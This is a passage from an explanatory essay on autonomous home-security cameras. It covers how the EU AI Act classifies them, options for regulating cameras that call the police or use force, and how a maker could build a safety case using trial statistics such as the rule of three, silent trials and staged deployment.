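| System that identifies a burglary suspect from a private camera | High-risk | It identifies someone who takes no active part |
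| Software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches police | High-risk | Annex III lists this use |

A doorbell that recognises visitors is hard to classify, but it looks closer to high-risk. It compares faces with a stored list, as the high-risk category requires, but the category covers only identification without the person's active involvement. Amazon (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it designed Familiar Faces for people close enough to the door to see and greet, which makes the feature sound like an entrance scanner. Under the draft, however, people are actively involved only if they consciously present themselves to the sensor, and a courier leaving a parcel doesn't do that.

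Automatic police calls are also borderline cases for the high-risk class. A system that raises an alert without an emergency call from a person is high-risk only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. A camera probably isn't high-risk if a dispatcher decides whether to act on its request, but it probably is if the police have agreed to attend every alert automatically. According to the European Commission, a system's class doesn't change if its maker adds a human reviewer or splits the system into separate programs that together serve a high-risk purpose.

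The second route into the high-risk class is product safety law. It covers AI that is a safety component of certain products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes products that need the assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, which will help makers of ordinary wireless cameras. The European Commission (2026) also expects many smart home appliances to fall outside this route.

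Nothing in Annex III of the AI Act clearly covers an armed camera that sprays everyone who stays in a zone, because the camera neither identifies nor dispatches anyone. EU machinery law might otherwise apply to a device with moving parts, but it excludes weapons. National weapons laws may ban the camera anyway, but under the AI Act it could be subject to lighter requirements than a doorbell that only recognises faces.

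Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. An organisation using remote face identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for public authorities. An automatic siren triggered by a match with a known burglar would break that rule. A siren triggered by "no match" might not break it, because the system hasn't identified anyone, even though this is the result that puts an innocent stranger at risk.

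The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users. The maker of a high-risk camera and any company that monitors it must still meet the Act's requirements, but the householder doesn't have to appoint anyone to oversee it. Courts haven't settled whether a camera that films the street counts as personal use under the AI Act. Ryneš's camera did not count as personal use under data protection law.

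The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that many of the technical standards are unfinished. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally doesn't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly, so makers have some reason to launch early.

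Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required makers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Alarm.com advertises that its warnings seem to come from a live operator. In Europe, such warnings could violate this rule, although a maker might argue that a one-way warning isn't an interaction.

### Rules for the householder's machine

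Regulators mostly control data, companies' claims, aircraft and the police, and a camera that uses force may involve none of these. Suppose a homeowner in an American state without a broad trap law installs a porch camera that sprays pepper gel at anyone who stays for ten seconds. If the camera doesn't scan faces, call anyone or fly, and its maker has advertised it honestly, she may break no rule aimed at such devices until it sprays someone.

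Few legislators have proposed rules for this case, so the main options adapt existing ones. The simplest would extend the Massachusetts bill to fixed devices and ban any machine that uses force on a person unless someone approves that use. A ban is easy to understand, and officials could enforce it against sellers without inspecting homes. It would also protect people like the deaf visitor, whom even better software may not reliably recognise. Opponents could object that a ban would stop a disabled resident from using a mild device against a violent intruder, and that a broad definition of force might include fog. A legislature could allow fog in locked, empty buildings, but makers could design products to exploit any exception.

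For police calls, states could update the old dialler bans to cover data as well as recorded voices, and require a person to review the evidence first. Florida's rule shows that a state can regulate this step, and emergency centres could enforce the review requirement by rejecting unreviewed alerts. Review would delay help when someone is in immediate danger, so the rule should exempt panic buttons that a person presses. A more serious objection is that a company could meet the rule with a tired agent who approves everything. The law would then need to set a standard for the agent's work, which is much harder to write and check.

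The EU could instead add autonomous security responses to its high-risk list. Makers would then have to test their systems and plan for oversight before selling them, which would help people who never chose to be on camera. But the Commission can add new uses by itself only within the eight areas already in Annex III, and home security isn't one of them. Adding an area would require legislation, and the EU recently delayed the existing duties. If the category included every talking doorbell, small makers would also face large costs for a feature that does little harm. Limiting it to systems that call the police or use force would avoid most of those costs.

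Regulators could also put duties on householders, who choose the camera's zone and hours and whether to switch on the automatic mode. Someone who points an armed camera at her front path has made a dangerous decision, perhaps against the maker's warning. But she can't test the model or read its code, and no agency can inspect millions of porches, so it would usually be more effective to make the manufacturer remove the dangerous setting.

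A lighter option is a public register of products that can call the police or use force, with mandatory reports of false calls and injuries. This could give courts and designers the injury rate they lack, and it would let mild products stay on sale while evidence accumulates. But makers often don't know what happened after the police arrived, so police departments would have to record which product made each call and report the outcome. The register might also require companies to keep more footage of innocent people, and it wouldn't protect the first people a bad product hurts.

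## What would a maker have to prove before the system may act alone?

In industries where a failure can kill many people, companies often have to write a safety case before a system goes into use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. A camera maker could write one for each response it wants the software to start by itself.

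### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended them to offshore oil platforms in 1992 and to railways in 1994. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in one standard notation.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless trains on a particular line and claims they would be acceptably safe there. In its argument, the company lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and explains how the design controls each one. The evidence might include brake tests and fault records. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument even if all the evidence were true. For example, if every brake test took place on dry rails, the results don't show that a train can stop on wet leaves.

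The American standard UL 4600 applies this method to cars, trucks and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard has no pass or fail criteria, as The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* notes, so a maker must choose an acceptable level of risk and defend that choice.

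In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which also rely on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules do set a benchmark. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must keep monitoring it after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). For a home camera, the equivalent benchmark would be a competent monitoring agent.

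Developers of advanced AI models have started writing safety cases too, but Feakins and colleagues think many of these rely too heavily on tests just before release. An aircraft's safety comes from careful engineering decisions throughout its design, as well as from testing. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. A camera maker could do this by submitting a low false alarm rate without showing how the design limits the harm of a mistake, such as by silencing the siren once the police are on their way.

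### A camera that calls the police

Suppose the maker claims, "This camera may call the police without human approval." The table lists five hazards and, for each, the evidence the maker would need and a doubt that could defeat that part of the argument.

| Hazard | Evidence the maker needs | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Misread visitor | False calls per home per year, at homes like the customer's | The camera can't see whether a visitor has permission |
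| Resident taken for an intruder | Missed matches at real front doors, by age, sex and skin tone, and proof that a key or code stops the call | A resident who has lost her keys may fail both checks |
| Hijacked account | Attacks by outside security testers, and a design that doesn't let someone turn on police calls with a password alone | The testers may miss a weakness, and a hoaxer can act out a threat without touching the account |
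| Poor light | Error rates by light, weather and distance, and a rule that blocks the call when the picture is too poor | The software may misjudge the quality of its own picture |
| Altered software | Checks that reject unauthorised changes, and a record of the version behind each call | An authorised update can also change whom the camera reports |

A long record of ordinary visits is almost no evidence that a system can resist hijacking, because an attacker looks for the one situation in which it fails. Following UL 4600 wouldn't be enough either. The standard's scope, as reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, includes foreseeable misuse and physical attacks on sensors but leaves most of information security to a general requirement for a security plan.

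The maker's argument fails for a camera on a front porch because the camera could mistake a guest for an intruder, and no test result can show whether a particular man trying the door handle is a guest. The maker could make a narrower claim, such as that the camera may call the police when someone forces a door or window of a locked house while the family is away. Few guests do that, so this claim is much easier to defend.

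Even the narrower claim has a problem if a monitoring agent is available. British safety regulation generally expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop adding precautions when the next one would take time and money grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An agent's check takes about 30 seconds and costs about a dollar, which is hard to call disproportionate.

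An automatic police call is easiest to defend as a backup in cases of forced entry when no agent answers within, say, a minute, because otherwise nobody would call. The maker would also have to publish how often the backup made the call, since a company could save money by employing too few agents and relying mostly on the backup.

### What a clean record proves

The maker still has to show how often the software is wrong. Take an armed camera that meets n innocent people during a trial and doesn't decide to fire at any of them. If its true rate of wrongful firing is p, and the encounters are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

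(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the camera makes no mistakes in n encounters and n is large, the maker can be 95% confident that the camera's error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the camera fires wrongly in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, the maker needs about 300,000 encounters without a mistake. If the camera makes one mistake, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the maker needs about 470,000 encounters.

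A million homes with 7,300 encounters each per year would have 7.3 billion encounters in total. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that could mean up to 73,000 wrongful firings a year. Lowering that limit to 73 would take 300 million encounters without a wrongful firing.

Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty proving safety. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo claimed to have covered 20 million when the paper appeared. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing test fleets could need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test-driving alone couldn't provide the proof.

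Camera makers can gather evidence much faster, because software can watch thousands of homes without acting. For police calls, the earlier assumptions were that a needless call does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, and that the software correctly reports 0.0095 burglaries per home a year. It can then make at most 0.0019 false calls per home a year. By the rule of three, the maker would have to test the software on 3 ÷ 0.0019, or about 1,600, homes for a year without a false call to show that it meets this limit. The number is the same for a porch and an empty house, because a busier camera must make fewer mistakes per visitor but also records visitors faster. If an agent is available, the stricter 99 percent threshold applies, and the maker needs about 30,000 homes.

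A large company could run either trial, but passing it would be hard. In 1,600 homes, the detector from the empty-house example would make about 800 false calls in a year, and the one from the porch example about 11,700. A system that only just met the target would have a 5 percent chance of making no false calls in a year. It would need a false-call rate one-tenth of the target to have about a three in four chance.

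The same trial provides much less evidence about missed burglars. About 16 burglaries would happen in the 1,600 homes, and a system that caught all 16 might still miss up to 17 percent of burglars in the long run. A maker should therefore report false calls and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that combining the two can make an assessor far too optimistic. In one example, an assessor who separated them needed about 1,000 times as many correct decisions to regain confidence after a single failure as one who combined them.

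### Forty-one porches

At 7,300 encounters a year each, 41 porches would supply the 300,000 clean encounters in about a year. But the encounters wouldn't be independent tests, because many would involve the same couriers on the same porches, with the same low sun on the glass doors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that software failures often cluster because a system that receives one input it can't handle tends to receive similar ones soon afterwards.

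Suppose one porch in 100 has a mirror that makes the armed camera fire wrongly once a week. A trial on 41 porches has about a 66 percent chance of including none of these, and the maker would then report no wrongful firings. A million homes would have about 10,000 such porches and 520,000 wrongful firings a year, seven times the supposed upper limit.

The maker needs to test more homes, because filming the same 41 porches for another ten years wouldn't reveal the problem. It can then apply the rule of three to the number of homes instead. If 300 randomly chosen homes have no recurring fault, probably fewer than one home in 100 has one. The tested homes also have to resemble customers' homes, and the houses of the company's own engineers may not.

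A long clean record can reduce confidence. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, their most cautious estimate of confidence first rose as clean results accumulated, then fell, because an extremely long run without failures is a reason to suspect that the test conditions have stayed easy.

A software update can invalidate earlier test results, because fixing the mirror problem might also make the camera mistake umbrellas for rifles. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the software version that the claim covers. If the maker updates its software every three months, the police trial would need about 6,400 homes instead of 1,600 to finish before the next version. A trial that short might also take place entirely in summer and include few dark evenings.

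The maker could instead run old recordings through the new version, which would quickly reveal some new mistakes. But the results would look too good if engineers had used those recordings to train or adjust the software, so an outside assessor should keep some recordings secret. A change to the phone app's colours shouldn't require a new trial, as long as the maker can show that the software judging visitors hasn't changed. Otherwise, automatic police calls should stay off until the new version has passed a trial.

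### Warnings and force

A camera that only gives spoken warnings needs a much shorter safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) mentions "inability arguments", which aim to show that a system can't cause a particular harm. For example, a camera with no way to contact the police can't send them to the wrong person, even if it misreads him. The remaining hazards include frightened children, neighbours who can't sleep, and a hijacker who shouts abuse through the speaker. The maker could control these with a volume limit, a short message and secure accounts.

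It would also need evidence that few innocent people enter the zone. In the earlier example, warning everyone broke even at about ten innocent visitors a year. The camera could silently count the people who enter before it lets the householder turn on warnings. By the rule of three, about 16 weeks without a visitor would show that there are likely to be fewer than ten a year, if those weeks are typical. A front path that couriers use would fail this test within days.

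Before the system may use force, its maker would need separate evidence for children, deaf visitors, paramedics and people who have surrendered. Suppose a paramedic visits the average home once every five years. Collecting 300,000 error-free encounters with paramedics would require monitoring 1.5 million homes for a year. The maker could use actors, but they would know they were in a test and might behave differently from a paramedic running towards a patient.

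The argument for force fails in an empty house, however accurate the device is, because nobody there is in danger. The maker could claim only that the device may use mild force against someone who is attacking a resident. The maker would then have to show why the resident or a remote agent couldn't trigger the device instead.

### A trial in stages

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a circular problem with driverless cars. Developers can't be confident that a car is safe until many people use it, but they can't justify letting many people use it until they are confident. They propose combining thorough testing with small pilots, close monitoring and a strong safety culture. A camera maker can avoid much of this problem by first running the software without letting it call the police or use force.

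In a silent trial, the software records each time it would have called the police, but doesn't call them. Any human monitoring continues as before. Reviewers judge the clips without seeing the software's decision, so automation bias doesn't affect them. The householder says who the visitor was.

A silent trial also makes mistakes easier to recognise. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car brakes by itself, a safe outcome doesn't show that it needed to brake. Similarly, if the police stop a man on the path, the maker may never learn that he was about to return a parcel. In a silent trial, nobody stops him, so the camera records him returning it.

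The maker also has to look for burglars the software missed, but nobody could review all 11.7 million porch encounters from 1,600 homes. Reviewing a random 1 percent, at a minute each, would take nearly 2,000 hours and probably include none of the 16 burglaries. The maker would find more of them through police reports and householders' accounts, and could have actors stage break-ins to provide a larger sample.

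Next, the maker should publish the error rates by light, weather and distance, and by visitors' age, sex, skin tone and disability. The overall rate can hide how little the trial shows about a small group. If a trial has 300,000 encounters, all without errors, and people with walking sticks make up 1 percent of them, it has only 3,000 encounters with that group. That is enough to show only that the group's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The maker should also publish failed trials, because a system that only just meets the target has a 5 percent chance of passing one trial but a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20.

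After that, the system could take only actions that people can easily reverse, such as notifying the householder or turning on a light. Next, it could give spoken warnings in places where few innocent people go. A device with a countdown would need a live test with its gun removed, because a silent trial can't show how visitors react to the countdown.

For police calls, the software would next propose each call and an agent would have to approve it. Each proposal that the agent rightly rejects is a near miss. Koopman and Wagner recommend tracking near misses because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. If near misses become rare enough to meet the target, and the local police agree, the maker could allow automatic calls for forced entry at a limited number of homes.

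The maker has to set the stopping rules before the trial starts. If an officer injures an innocent person or points a gun at one after an automatic call, all automatic calls should stop until an independent investigator has found the cause. For less serious false calls, stopping the trial after a set number would work better than stopping it after the first. A system that just meets the target would average three false calls a year in 1,600 homes. Its trial would have a 95 percent chance of ending within a year if the limit were one false call, but only about a 1 percent chance if the limit were eight. A system ten times worse would typically reach eight in about 14 weeks.

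### Human guards and the cost of waiting

A vision-language model has to meet a stricter standard than a human guard because society has less experience with how it makes judgements. A guard can start work after a short course, without first being tested on 300,000 strangers. Koopman and Wagner discuss the same point for drivers. A short road test is enough for people because society has long experience of how human judgement develops, and also relies on minimum ages, supervised practice and insurance.

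A good reply to this objection is that all copies of a model share any fault the trial missed, whereas human guards make different mistakes. This is a better reply than pointing to the number of homes, because guards who met the same 7.3 billion visitors and made mistakes at the same rate would wrong just as many people.

The software shouldn't have to be perfect, since human agents also miss burglars and approve false alarms. A fair test would give the same clips to trained agents and to the software. If the software made fewer mistakes of both kinds, for every group of visitors, there would be little reason to prefer an agent working alone. The test should also include agents and software working together, which might be better than either alone. No camera maker appears to have published such a comparison.

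The other objection is that people will lose lives and property while they wait for proof. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep them off the market until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and they save 580,000. Kalra and Groves, who built the model, examined 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them.

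This is a good argument against demanding perfection but a much weaker one for skipping the trial. The cars in the early scenario are already safer than people, and Kalra acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. Another assumption in the model is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, but cameras can collect much of the same experience silently, without putting visitors at risk.

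The harm from delaying these cameras is also easier to limit. By the earlier estimates, a million homes would have about 10,000 burglaries a year, and skipping a fast agent's 30-second check would bring the police in time for about 400 more of them. Waiting would lose that benefit if the software is good. But if it is no better than the empty-house detector, releasing it without a trial would cause about 500,000 false police calls in the same year.

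Homes without an agent could lose much more by waiting. If the police treated every call as urgent, automatic calls might bring them in time to as many as 7,700 of the 10,000 burglaries. A maker could reasonably start with these homes once the silent trial is over, and limit the calls to forced entry. Until then, residents would still get phone alerts and could call the police themselves, although someone asleep or on a plane might not see the alert in time.
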